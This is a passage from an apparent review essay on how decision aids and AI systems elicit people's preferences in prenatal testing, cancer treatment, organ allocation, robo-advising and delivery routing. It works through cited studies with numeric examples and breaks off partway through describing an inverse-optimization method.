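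Suppose 10,000 women each have a 1 in 250 chance of carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome, so that 40 are affected. Suppose also that amniocentesis causes a miscarriage in 1% of cases, and that the new blood test detects 99% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If all the women have amniocentesis, it causes 100 miscarriages. If only women with a positive blood test have it, about 50 need the procedure, and the expected number of miscarriages falls to 0.5. But the blood test misses, on average, 0.4 of the 40 affected pregnancies, along with some other disorders.

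Before the blood test was available, an aid had good reason to ask a woman how she regarded miscarriage. Her answer now matters much less to whether she should start testing than whether she wants to know the result and what she would do with it. An aid still using the old model would use up her patience on the wrong questions. The dynamics were the same for every user and fairly well known, but they changed over time.

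The choice still depends on values. *The Meaning of Screening* (2026) treats it as a preference-based decision with no single correct option. New tests also raise questions, such as whether a laboratory should report a genetic variant whose significance is uncertain. *Factors that impact on women's decision-making around prenatal genomic tests* surveyed 1,239 women in eight countries. They generally wanted as much information as possible, including uncertain findings, but their preferences on this point differed between countries. In 2014, Kuppermann and colleagues worried that a simple blood test might become routine before women had considered whether they wanted its result.

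Even estimates of the risk of amniocentesis still differ after decades of use. *20-year experience on prenatal diagnosis in a reference university medical genetics center*, a study from Turkey, puts the added risk of miscarriage at about 1% to 2%. A hospital leaflet, Allina Health's *considering your options for prenatal screening*, puts the risk of any complication from invasive tests below 1 in 500. Suppose a miscarriage would lower a woman's utility by 0.2 and a definite answer would raise it by 0.001. Her expected loss from miscarriage is 0.002 at a risk of 1%, so she should decline the test, but only 0.0004 at a risk of 0.2%, so she should accept it.

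The risk may also depend on who performs the test. In *Helping Patients and Physicians Reach Individualized Medical Decisions*, Karni, Leshno and Rapaport have the doctor describe the options and their risks, and the patient value the outcomes. Their model lets the probabilities vary with the patient's characteristics, the treatment, the physician and the facility, so a single shared table of risks would not be enough.

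### When the prognosis matters more

A trial's average result can hide differences between patients that are as hard to observe as their utilities. These differences can matter more to the decision than their values do.

Suppose a fifth of the men in the simplified prostate case have an aggressive tumour. It spreads in 47% of these men if they wait and in 23.5% if they have surgery, while the other tumours never spread. Averaged over all the men, this gives the trial's figures of 9.4% and 4.7%. If the risk of leakage is the same for both types of tumour, and u is a man's utility for leakage, the expected utilities are:

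| Type of tumour | Surgery | Waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.525 + 0.24u | 0.42 + 0.11u | Surgery, whatever u is |
| Other | 0.76 + 0.24u | 0.89 + 0.11u | Waiting, unless u is 1, when they tie |

A man who knows which tumour he has does not need to think about u. The options looked close, and the choice seemed to depend on his values, only because the average mixed two groups of men with clear and opposite answers. If the aid starts with equal probability for every u between 0 and 1, a perfect test of tumour type is worth 0.034 to a man who does not know his type. That is four times the value of the best question about leakage, which is worth nothing once he has the test result.

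No real test separates tumours this cleanly, and many men would still face a close decision after a scan and a biopsy. But the example shows that a decision can depend on preferences partly because the prognosis is uncertain. In such cases, better prediction can remove the need for elicitation. The early papers did not cover this possibility because they treated the dynamics as given.

### What trials of decision aids measure

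Most decision aids that patients use today are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and help people think about what matters to them. They are much simpler than the software described in earlier sections. In the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) pooled 209 randomized trials covering 71 different decisions and 107,698 participants.

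| Outcome, compared with usual care | Effect of decision aids | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge, on a scale of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 |
| Length of consultation, if the aid was used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 8 |

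The first row matters most for the bottleneck claim. If 30% of patients in usual care made an informed choice that fitted their values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise this to about 53%. Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to this ratio, and Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* has only moderate confidence in it for that reason. The outcome also depends on both knowledge and values, so an aid could improve it by teaching patients the risks, without eliciting their preferences. The evidence for gains in knowledge is much stronger.

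Newer evidence has similar gaps. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* reports that men in routine German care knew more and had less decisional conflict and distress after using the aid. The study compared the same men before and after, so some of the change might have happened without the aid. None of the three measures shows whether a man chose the treatment that suited his values.

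At least one study has directly tested software that adapts its questions to each patient. For *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) recruited 282 people in the Netherlands who had, or had previously had, a cancer other than lung cancer. Participants imagined that they had early-stage lung cancer and could choose between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy. They all read the same information. One group answered no questions about values before the survey, another ranked six features of the treatments, and a third compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments. The software used each person's earlier answers to choose pairs that the person was likely to value almost equally.

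The adaptive questions did not reduce decisional conflict or make people feel clearer about their values, but they led to more choices that fitted those values than asking no questions did. This could plausibly be a real benefit that people don't notice, since they can choose well without feeling clearer.

The measure of fit is crude, though. The researchers added it after collecting the data, and it counts only the feature that matters most to each person, so it leaves out the trade-offs that the paired comparisons were meant to reveal. They used the adaptive task to identify that feature in one group and a ranking in the others, which could account for some of the difference.

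These aids do less than the early papers proposed. The Dutch program showed participants which features mattered most to them but not which treatment fitted their answers. Software that focuses on prediction, such as the system described earlier that forecasts quality of life after surgery, often elicits no preferences. So aids that combine a personal forecast with personal utilities are still uncommon, and the trials provide little evidence of how well one would work.

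### Patients who cannot answer

An unconscious patient, or one with advanced dementia, cannot answer questions, so doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies that compared predictions by relatives and other representatives with patients' answers about hypothetical treatments. The predictions were right 68% of the time.

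In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model that would use surveys to predict a patient's choice from the choices of people with similar characteristics. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version, in which a language model would learn from the patient's own writing and records.

The accuracy of such a model is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the experiments with lotteries and survey answers described earlier, most of the accuracy came from information about what people in general choose. If medical choices follow the same pattern, a model could look accurate while capturing little about the individual patient.

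Accuracy is also the wrong target when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose 80% of people would refuse a ventilator in a certain condition. Wrongly withholding it lowers a patient's utility by 0.5, and wrongly using it lowers it by 0.1. A rule that never uses the ventilator is right for 80% of patients and has an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A rule that always uses it is right for only 20% but has a lower average loss, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A predictor needs to estimate how strongly patients would object to each mistake, which a survey of yes-or-no choices does not measure.

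Critics object that a patient exercises no autonomy when a model chooses for him based on his age or religion. Defenders can reply that a relative's guess is not his choice either, and that a more accurate guess serves his wishes better. This reply works only if he would accept the method. Some people would rather have their daughter decide, even if she is more likely than the model to be wrong, and others would want to spare her the decision. People could state that preference in advance and give permission to use their messages or records. For patients who never did, a prediction is easier to defend as information for the family than as a replacement for the family's judgment.

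### One policy for every patient

Some medical decisions cannot follow each patient's values, because patients compete for the same resource, such as a donor heart. Zilberstein and colleagues, whose results on the number of questions appeared earlier, applied their method to the rules for allocating hearts in the United States.

Earlier work on organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should have priority, or which patient characteristic should count for more. To answer well, a person has to guess how such a priority would affect the whole system. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare results. In one comparison, the second option had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year than the first, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could prefer either option or say it was too close to decide. The researchers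 then used a simulator and an optimization program to find which allocation policy would serve the stated goals.

This separates values from predictions cleanly, but it leaves out objections to how results are achieved. For example, someone may think it wrong to rank patients by neighbourhood, whatever the year-end totals.

The 26 participants came from academic communities and needed an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). People who gave up did so after about eight questions, so an interview this long may favor patient people. The 75.8% match with participants' answers to ten further questions, mentioned earlier, rises to 80.0% when answers that the choice was too close to call are excluded.

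Thirteen participants had also explained their answers in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models to see whether the models could detect preferences that a weighted sum misses. The best model predicted 79.2% of the 130 answers correctly, against 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference is four answers, so the language models appear to have brought no gain.

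The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to maximize the resulting objective. They tested the policy in a simulator that replayed real records from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current rules, a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and the best allocation possible in hindsight.

| | Current rules | Most life years | Trained policy | Hindsight |
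|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Average miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility with the averaged weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

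Elicitation explains little of the rise from 0.66 to 0.95. The simple rule, which uses none of the participants' weights, reaches 0.92 and accounts for 0.122 of the total utility improvement of 0.133. The trained policy adds the remaining 0.011, less than half of the 0.025 by which it still falls short of hindsight.

Prediction is the harder part here. The life years are projections of how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than on the waiting list, and no record contains both outcomes for the same person. A policy that selects patients with the highest projections will also tend to select those whose projections are too high, so model errors could make the gain look larger than it is.

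Participants gave survival on the waiting list 28% of the total weight, second only to life years at 37%. But the four policies differ in waiting-list survival by only 0.3 percentage points, so this weight hardly affects the choice among them, and estimating it more precisely would change little. The weight could matter more if future policies differ more on survival, which is one reason Zilberstein and colleagues wanted to learn the whole utility function.

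A single policy also removes one of the main reasons for calling preferences a bottleneck, because the work of elicitation no longer grows with each new patient. People still differ, however, and the policy has to combine their preferences. For transplants to patients who are hard to match for biological reasons, the average weight was 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.16, so the average describes few of the participants well. The COVID-19 study described earlier avoided this problem by recommending a separate policy to each participant, which a real hospital could not do.

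Averaging people's weights also requires a common scale. Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about life years and fairness. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the average gives life years three times the weight of fairness. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, the second person's weights are each about 0.71, and the ratio falls to about 2.4. Without any change in either person's preferences, a policy that gives up 2.7 units of fairness for each unit of life years gained would pass on the first scale and fail on the second.

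Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging requires such a choice and that other rules for combining preferences are possible. Somebody also has to decide whose answers to include. Patients on the waiting list, donors' families and the taxpayers who fund part of the system could all claim a say, and asking them more questions would not settle how much weight each group's answers should get.

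## Finance: risk tolerance and uncertain returns

Because returns are hard to forecast, investment advice is a less clear case of a preference bottleneck than it first appears. It seems a clearer case than medicine because all of an adviser's clients face the same market, so one forecast can serve them all, while they differ in how much risk they will accept, when they need their money and what they want it for. But the average return on stocks is very hard to estimate, and a shared forecast can be wrong for every client at once.

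### Two ways to get a portfolio wrong

Suppose a client divides her savings between a fund of stocks and a safe deposit. The standard formula for the proportion that should go into stocks, which builds on work by the economist Harry Markowitz in 1952, is:

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ − r is the *excess return*, the fund's expected yearly return minus the safe rate. The fund's *volatility* σ is the standard deviation of its yearly returns, and γ is the client's risk aversion. The formula finds the portfolio with the highest expected return after subtracting a risk penalty of γ/2 times the variance of the portfolio's return. The return left after this penalty is the certain return that the client would find equally attractive. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) reports that most *robo-advisers* (automated investment managers) use this kind of calculation.

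With a volatility of 18%, the formula gives these proportions in stocks:

| Excess return | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 4 | Risk aversion 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 46% | 23% | 15% |
| 5% | 77% | 39% | 26% |
| 7% | 108% (she borrows to invest) | 54% | 36% |

The proportion a client holds in stocks depends heavily on the client's risk aversion, and also on the forecast excess return. At an excess return of 5%, raising risk aversion from 2 to 6 cuts the proportion from 77% to 26%. At a risk aversion of 4, the proportion rises from 23% to 54% as the excess return goes from 3% to 7%.

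Historical data cannot reliably distinguish these forecasts. With annual volatility of 18%, the average return over fifty years has a standard error of 18% / √50, or about 2.5 percentage points. If stocks beat the safe rate by an average of 5% a year over that period, the true expected premium could easily be 3% or 7%. Daily prices help to measure volatility but not the average return, which depends almost entirely on the first and last prices. Halving the standard error would take 200 years of data from an unchanging economy.

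An error in the forecast also skews every client's portfolio in the same direction. If an adviser assumes 5% and the true figure is 3%, each client holds two-thirds more in stocks than she should, no matter how carefully the adviser has measured her risk aversion.

In a simple example, learning a client's risk aversion is worth nearly as much as learning the true excess return. Suppose the excess return is 5% and a new client's risk aversion is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. Without knowing which, an aid should put 39% in stocks for everybody. This costs the least risk-averse clients the equivalent of 0.48% of their savings a year and the most risk-averse 0.16%, for an average of 0.21% across all clients. Given the standard error above, learning the true excess return would be worth about 0.25% a year to a client with a risk aversion of 4.

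In this example, the client's risk tolerance and the true excess return are about equally important unknowns, though a wider or narrower spread of clients would change that. A developer can learn more about risk tolerance, because a client can answer questions about it in a few minutes, while nobody can find out the true excess return. That is a good reason to work on elicitation, but it doesn't show that the dynamics are well understood.

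### Questionnaires and suitability rules

Most robo-advisers measure risk tolerance with an online questionnaire. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one, used by the American firm Wealthfront. Wealthfront asks clients how they would react to a large market loss, and whether they care more about making gains, avoiding losses or both equally. It combines the answers with facts such as the years left until retirement, and places each client on a scale from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. At the time, its competitor Betterment used age, income, goals and time horizon, but not the client's attitude to risk.

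Some of these inputs, such as a client's age and income, are recorded facts rather than preferences, and they affect the right portfolio even for people who feel the same about risk. A banker whose salary falls when the market does should usually hold fewer stocks than a civil servant. Goals are harder to fit into the formula. Someone who needs a fixed sum for a house next year may care much more about falling short of that sum than about exceeding it, which a single number for risk aversion does not capture.

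The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, require advisers to ask about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance), and to recommend only what is suitable. In the United States, robo-advisers have a legal duty to act in the client's best interest. Singapore's financial regulator proposed in 2017 that robo-advisers be required to resolve inconsistent answers by asking more questions or contacting the client. None of these requirements specifies what proportion of stocks a client's answers should lead to, so two firms could both comply and still recommend quite different portfolios to the same person.

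Questionnaires seem to be an unreliable way to measure risk tolerance. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment by Yook and Everett in which the same investors completed six standard questionnaires and the results correlated only weakly, so at most one of the six can have been accurate. Holt and Laury found that people accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones. A client who says on a questionnaire that she would wait for the market to recover may therefore act differently after losing a third of her savings.

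### Whose preferences does the portfolio reflect?

Even a good questionnaire is useful only if the adviser acts on the answers. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, examined the accounts of about 800,000 Canadian clients and more than 10,000 human advisers. On average, clients with the lowest stated risk tolerance held 40% of their portfolio in risky assets, and those with the highest held 80%. But risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and the other recorded client characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation in this share between clients. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 32%.

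Clients might choose advisers who share their outlook, in which case the adviser's identity would reflect client preferences missing from the records. Foerster and colleagues tested this by studying clients who had changed advisers. Fixed differences between these clients, whatever their cause, explained 30% of the variation in risk-taking, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 45%. So clients have lasting differences that the files do not record, which is an argument for better elicitation, but advisers also have a large separate effect. The adviser's personal portfolio was the best predictor of a client's risk-taking.

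This failure differs from the one the early AI papers described. The firms had already asked clients about risk tolerance, but the advisers made limited use of the answers. Software can at least apply a client's answers consistently, although its developers choose the formula and the forecast.

The average client paid 2.7% of her assets a year in fees, 1.7 percentage points more than for a *lifecycle fund*, which automatically moves from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches. In the example above, giving everybody the same portfolio costs an average of 0.21% a year, an eighth of those extra fees. A cheap standard fund can therefore be better for a client than an expensive portfolio that fits her perfectly. The advisers persuaded people to invest more in stocks, raising the share by about 30 percentage points among households whose use of an adviser depended on a change in regulation. Foerster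 and colleagues estimate that this added 1.8% a year to expected returns, nearly all of which went on the extra fees.

### When to ask again

A robo-adviser manages money for years, so it can learn from a client's later choices and ask her again when her circumstances change. But asking takes up the client's time. Alsabah and colleagues model an adviser that decides each month whether to choose a portfolio itself or ask the client to choose one, which they assume takes her an hour. At the median American income, an hour is worth about 0.08% of an average $37,500 account, so asking every month would cost her nearly 1% of her investment a year.

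A client's choices are only a rough guide to her risk aversion, because she sometimes acts more boldly or more cautiously than she feels. Her attitude may also differ between calm and volatile markets. The automated adviser therefore asks her to choose five times in each of three market conditions, averages the risk aversion implied by her choices, and then makes later decisions without asking her. In simulations, within two years its yearly results came close to those of an adviser that knew her risk aversion from the start.

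Five choices are far too few to identify her risk aversion exactly. Alsabah and colleagues use a scale from 2.2 to 8.3 (each value is half the γ used above), and let her choices stray by up to 3 points in either direction. Under one of their worst-case formulas, finding her value to the nearest 0.1 with 95% confidence could take about 24,800 choices in each market condition. The average of five choices is typically off by about 0.8, but that is accurate enough because small errors in a portfolio cause very small losses. In the formula for w, halving an error in the proportion of stocks cuts the loss to a quarter.

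The model makes two favourable assumptions: the client's mistakes average out to zero, and the adviser has no uncertainty about the market. The second assumption matters for learning preferences as well as for choosing portfolios. Suppose a client expects an excess return of 3% and puts 39% of her savings in stocks. Her choice implies a risk aversion of 2.4, but an adviser that assumes she expects 5% will infer 4. This does no harm as long as the adviser keeps its own forecast at 5%, because it will recommend the same 39%. If it later lowers its forecast to 3%, it will cut her stocks to 23%, although 39% was already right for that forecast.

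In Capponi and colleagues' model, a client's risk aversion rises with age, varies with the state of the economy, and sometimes shifts because of personal events such as a change in income. The adviser can track age and the economy by itself, but it has to ask the client about personal events, and recent returns distort her answers. In one illustration, she reports a risk aversion 24% too low after a good quarter and 30% too high after a bad one. If her true risk aversion is 4 and the excess return is 5%, the proportion in stocks would be 51% after the good quarter and 30% after the bad one.

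Asking less often reduces this distortion, because good and bad months partly cancel out over a longer period. But it leaves the adviser with older information. With the bias and volatility from that illustration and a 5% chance each month of a personal change, their approximate formula gives these average errors in the client's estimated risk tolerance:

| How often the adviser asks | Average error |
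|---|---|
| Every month | 18% |
| Every four months | 12% |
| Once a year | 18% |

An adviser can therefore ask too often, even if the questions take none of the client's time. Consistent with this, Wealthfront limited clients to one change of risk score a month and encouraged those who tried to make more than three in a year to find another investment manager.

The result depends on which changes in the client's risk tolerance count as real. Capponi and colleagues treat greater caution in a recession as part of her true preferences and greater caution after a market fall as a bias. Her choices alone could not establish this distinction, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. It is a judgment about what is reasonable, and it affects how her money is invested. Capponi and colleagues also suggest that the adviser should hold the proportion of stocks steady through recessions, when investors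 are usually paid more for taking risk, even though the client would then want to take less.

### GUIDE: a structured interview about portfolios

A single number for risk aversion leaves out fees, taxes, ethical concerns and much else that investors care about. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns several such preferences through conversation. Like OPEN, the system combines a language model with a separate Bayesian record of the user's preferences.

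GUIDE describes each portfolio by measured features, such as volatility and fees, and groups these into *dimensions* of preference. A portfolio's utility is the weighted sum of its scores on these dimensions. A portfolio scores highly on the dimension called risk tolerance if it has low volatility, few stocks and many bonds, so a large weight on that dimension means the user wants safety.

The system represents its uncertainty about the weights with 200 *particles*, each of which is a possible set of weights with a probability. After each answer, the system updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. If a few particles hold most of the probability, it creates new particles by slightly varying the most likely ones.

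GUIDE can gather evidence in several ways:

- It can ask the user to choose between two portfolios.
- It can ask which of two dimensions matters more to her.
- It can ask about rules, such as "nothing above 40% risk", and whether she would ever break them.
- It can interpret free text, which a language model converts into evidence about every dimension at once.
- It can propose a new dimension if she mentions something that the existing ones do not cover.

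An interview starts with a discovery phase, in which the system looks for the dimensions that matter to the user. It then estimates their weights, mostly by asking the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the portfolio ranking. This is closer to the decision than OPEN's rule, which is based on uncertainty about the weights, but the system can still use questions to settle the order of portfolios the user would never buy.

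The starting probabilities come from a 2024 survey of American investors. A program searches the survey for groups that differ from the average and writes a rule for each. For example, if investors over 55 have a clearly shorter time horizon, the system starts with a higher probability of a short horizon for a new user over 55. A developer can read, change or delete every rule before the system uses it.

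Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, from an aggressive young saver to a cautious retiree. Claude Sonnet 5 played each investor according to hidden preference weights. After each of 15 turns, the system recommended one of 75 portfolios, and the researchers measured that portfolio's regret relative to the investor's best portfolio. They ran 50 simulations per investor and compared GUIDE with OPEN and with PEBOL, a 2024 system that asks yes-or-no questions and updates its estimate of each portfolio directly.

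| Average regret after | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, choices between portfolios only, no survey or discovery | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE, choices between portfolios only, with survey and discovery | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

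The full system did very well for five turns, but by turn 15 its regret had more than doubled and it was slightly behind the simplest version. Tiwari and colleagues think that some later questions looked informative but disturbed an estimate that was already good. They say that in normal use a stopping rule would end the interview once progress levels off. The version that asked only for choices between portfolios had almost the same early results and stayed stable, so the variety of question types brought little benefit in this test.

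Adding the survey without the discovery phase did not obviously help either, as regret at turn 1 stayed almost unchanged at 0.444. The large improvement came only when the researchers also added discovery, and they did not test discovery without the survey.

GUIDE's lead over OPEN and PEBOL may be partly due to its language model. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Tiwari and colleagues also let both models interview the investors without any added structure. GUIDE's advantage over these interviewers was much narrower than the table suggests. It reached its lowest regret faster than they did for two of the five investors, and Tiwari and colleagues describe its results for the other three as competitive.

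The simulated investors also suited GUIDE because their utility was a weighted sum of portfolio features, much as GUIDE assumes, and their preferences were settled from the start. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The portfolios' expected returns were fixed inputs, so the test does not show what happens when those forecasts are wrong.

### Language models advising real people

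Many people already ask general-purpose chatbots financial questions. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of adults in the United Kingdom had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Of those, 37% had used it for investment research and recommendations.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory test of a language-model adviser with 64 participants. Each participant read a short description of an investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends, and played that investor in a conversation with the model. The model asked about preferences until it judged that it had enough information, which took a median of about five minutes. It then discussed individual stocks with the participant, who rated them. A financial expert had already scored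 how well each stock suited each investor.

The model often matched human advisers at eliciting preferences, but had trouble when an investor's needs conflicted. When it misunderstood the investor, its advice had little effect or steered the participant towards unsuitable stocks. Participants did not notice the difference in quality. They trusted an adviser with an extroverted personality more, and were more satisfied with it, although it gave worse advice. Developers therefore cannot use satisfaction to check whether an aid has understood its users. The participants were playing assigned roles, so the researchers knew the right answers, but the participants did not have to work out their own preferences.

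People also act on advice that takes no account of their preferences. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI-recommended portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had each produced one of the portfolios in 2024 from the same table of products, with no information about the participant.

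Choi and colleagues found that about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Most participants (81%) changed their portfolio, and nearly all of these moved towards the advice, on average about halfway. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference. The aggressive advice raised both expected return and risk, with no detectable change in the *Sharpe ratio*, the excess return per unit of volatility.

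Changing γ in the formula for w likewise moves a client to more or less risk without changing the Sharpe ratio. The participants who followed the advice had in effect partly adopted a risk tolerance that came from a language model, much as the Canadian clients ended up with portfolios like their advisers' own. Both models are now old, and newer ones may recommend different portfolios. But any model that recommends a portfolio without eliciting risk tolerance must rely on an assumed level.

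Users vary in how much they tell a financial decision aid about their situation and wishes. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) surveyed the prompts people write when they want help with spending, saving and investing, and simulated how following the advice would affect household finances over a lifetime. It found that differences in advice come partly from what users ask and what information they provide, and partly from the models' abilities. An aid that first asks a few questions about risk, goals and when the user will need the money would depend less on how well the user writes a prompt.

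## Logistics: objectives that planners and drivers do not write down

Every working day, a delivery firm decides which vehicle visits which customers, and in what order. Planning software needs a model of the task, which includes the road map, travel times, vehicles and the day's orders. It also needs weights for how much the firm cares about distance, late deliveries, the length of each driver's day, a fair division of work and keeping drivers on roads they know. These weights are the firm's preferences, and most firms have never written them down.

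Suppose plan A covers 100 km and makes three deliveries late, while plan B covers 112 km and makes none late. If the firm would drive up to w extra kilometres to avoid one late delivery, plan A is equivalent to an on-time plan of 100 + 3w km, so plan B is better when w is above 4. Software that minimizes distance sets w to zero and always picks plan A, and a dispatcher who disagrees has to change the plan by hand.

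### How far people depart from the shortest plan

Such changes seem to be common. In *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions* (2019), Canoy and Guns, who worked with a small transport company, observed that route planners "heavily modify" the software's plans or adapt an old plan that worked. *Learn-n-Route* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2021) compares 49 of the company's daily plans with plans that minimize distance. The distance-minimizing plans put 43.7% of stops on a different route from the planners' and left out 73.8% of the planners' legs (direct trips from one stop to the next). The figure for legs exaggerates the disagreement, because reversing a loop barely changes its length but makes every leg count as different. The planners' routes were about 4% longer, at 412 km a day against 395 km.

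Larger-scale evidence comes from the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a 2021 contest run by Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. (The "last mile" is the final trip from a depot to customers' doors.) Amazon released 6,112 routes that its drivers had taken in five American metropolitan areas, with an average of 148 stops. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, by the contest's winners Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), compares 1,107 of the best-rated routes with the fastest possible routes for the same stops. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer on average, or 3 hours 24 minutes of travel instead of 3 hours 1 minute.

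Both comparisons measure the distance from a theoretical optimum, not how often people override a plan. Amazon reports that drivers "frequently deviate" from the routes its software originally proposed, but it did not release those routes. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) cites a finding by Li and Phillips that most last-mile deliveries do not go to schedule, but a van can fall behind schedule while following its route exactly.

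### A preference, or a fact missing from the map

Amazon's explanation is that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together. Most of this is information about the dynamics. A driver who avoids a street because there is nowhere to park may want a quick delivery, just as the firm does, but have a better model of how to achieve it. Canoy and colleagues give examples that are closer to preferences, such as where drivers like to stop for lunch. Their planners also knew which drivers were more flexible about taking extra stops. This is partly a fact about the drivers and partly a judgment about what to ask of them.

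The same override can reflect an error in the software's travel time or a driver's preference. Suppose the software sends a van down a street that it expects to take 5 minutes, and the driver takes an 8-minute detour instead. Lorries may unload on that street every morning, so that it really takes 12 minutes. Or it may take 5 minutes, and he dislikes it enough to spend 3 more minutes avoiding it. In the first case, the developer should correct the travel time for every driver, but only for mornings. In the second, the correction should apply to him alone and at all hours.

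If the driver is avoiding a queue but the routing software records a preference, it would keep vans off the street in the afternoon, when the street is clear, and even after the unloading stops. If the driver simply dislikes the street but the software records a queue, it would send every other driver on a pointless detour. Watching this driver take the detour again wouldn't show which explanation is right because, as with any inference from behaviour, different motives can produce the same choice. Timing other vehicles on the street would show whether there is a queue.

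*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) examined why people on everyday car trips leave the route that a navigation app recommends. It attributes 34% of deviations to situational awareness, mostly cases where the road ahead did not match what the app had led the driver to expect. Unfamiliar roads were another common reason, especially on commutes when drivers were in no hurry. Trips with a deviation took an average of 3.1 minutes longer than the app had estimated, but with 53 trips and a standard deviation of 12.35 minutes, that average is compatible with no delay. Delivery drivers also work under different pressures, so these findings may not apply to them.

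### Learning the steps that planners favour

Planners may find it hard to list their objectives, but they leave a record of their decisions. Canoy and Guns use this record to estimate the probability that a vehicle leaving one stop will go to each of the other stops next. If vehicles leaving stop 1 went to stop 2 on eight days and to stop 3 on two, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The program adds a small constant to every count so that a trip no vehicle has made yet does not get a probability of zero.

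The most likely plan is the one whose legs have the highest product of probabilities. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the program gives each leg a value of −log p, where p is its probability. Here the leg to stop 2 has a value of 0.22 and the leg to stop 3 has a value of 1.61. Ordinary routing software can then find the plan with the lowest total, as it would with distances, while respecting the number of vehicles and their capacity.

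Canoy and colleagues tested this on 201 daily plans from nine months at the company. They predicted each test day's plan from earlier plans for the same day of the week, giving recent plans more weight. They also combined the learned probabilities with probabilities based on distance.

| Plan | Stops on a different route from the planners' | Planners' legs missing | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
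| Distance only | 43.7% | 73.8% | 395 km |
| 20% learned, 80% distance | 19.7% | 22.5% | 413 km |
| Learned only | 17.0% | 19.5% | 421 km |
| The planners' own | 0% | 0% | 412 km |

Blending in a small share of learned preference removes most of the disagreement and adds almost no distance compared with what the planners already drove. Using only the learned probabilities reduces the disagreement little further and adds 8 km, so Canoy and colleagues recommend the blend.

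The method learns habits more than objectives. In the version tested, the latest plan for the same weekday gets about 70% of the weight and the one before it 21%, so the program largely starts from last week's plan, as the planners themselves often do. This worked well partly because the customers were so regular. Of the 73 stops in the data, 14 appeared in nearly every plan. The weighting also helped when business fell from about 35 stops a day to 25. Errors rose sharply, but with this weighting they came back down almost at once, while treating all past plans equally did worst.

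When business fell, the program had to relearn many steps because the stops had changed, even though the planners may have wanted the same things as before. The probabilities do not include weights such as "one late delivery is worth 6 km", which would have carried over to the new customers unchanged.

### Inverse optimization

*Inverse optimization* estimates the weights under which past plans would have been the best available, or nearly so. In the example at the start, a dispatcher who chooses plan B shows that w is at least 4. If on another day she accepts one late delivery to cut a route from 97 km to 90 km, w is at most 7. Each decision narrows the range if she knew the alternatives and the software has the right distances and delivery times.

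Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, applied the idea to Amazon's routes. They did not use a few general weights like w. Amazon divides cities into small zones, and the researchers learned a cost for travelling between each pair of zones. Training works as follows:

1. Start with the straight-line distance between zones as the cost.
2. Take a past route and compute the cheapest order in which to visit its zones.
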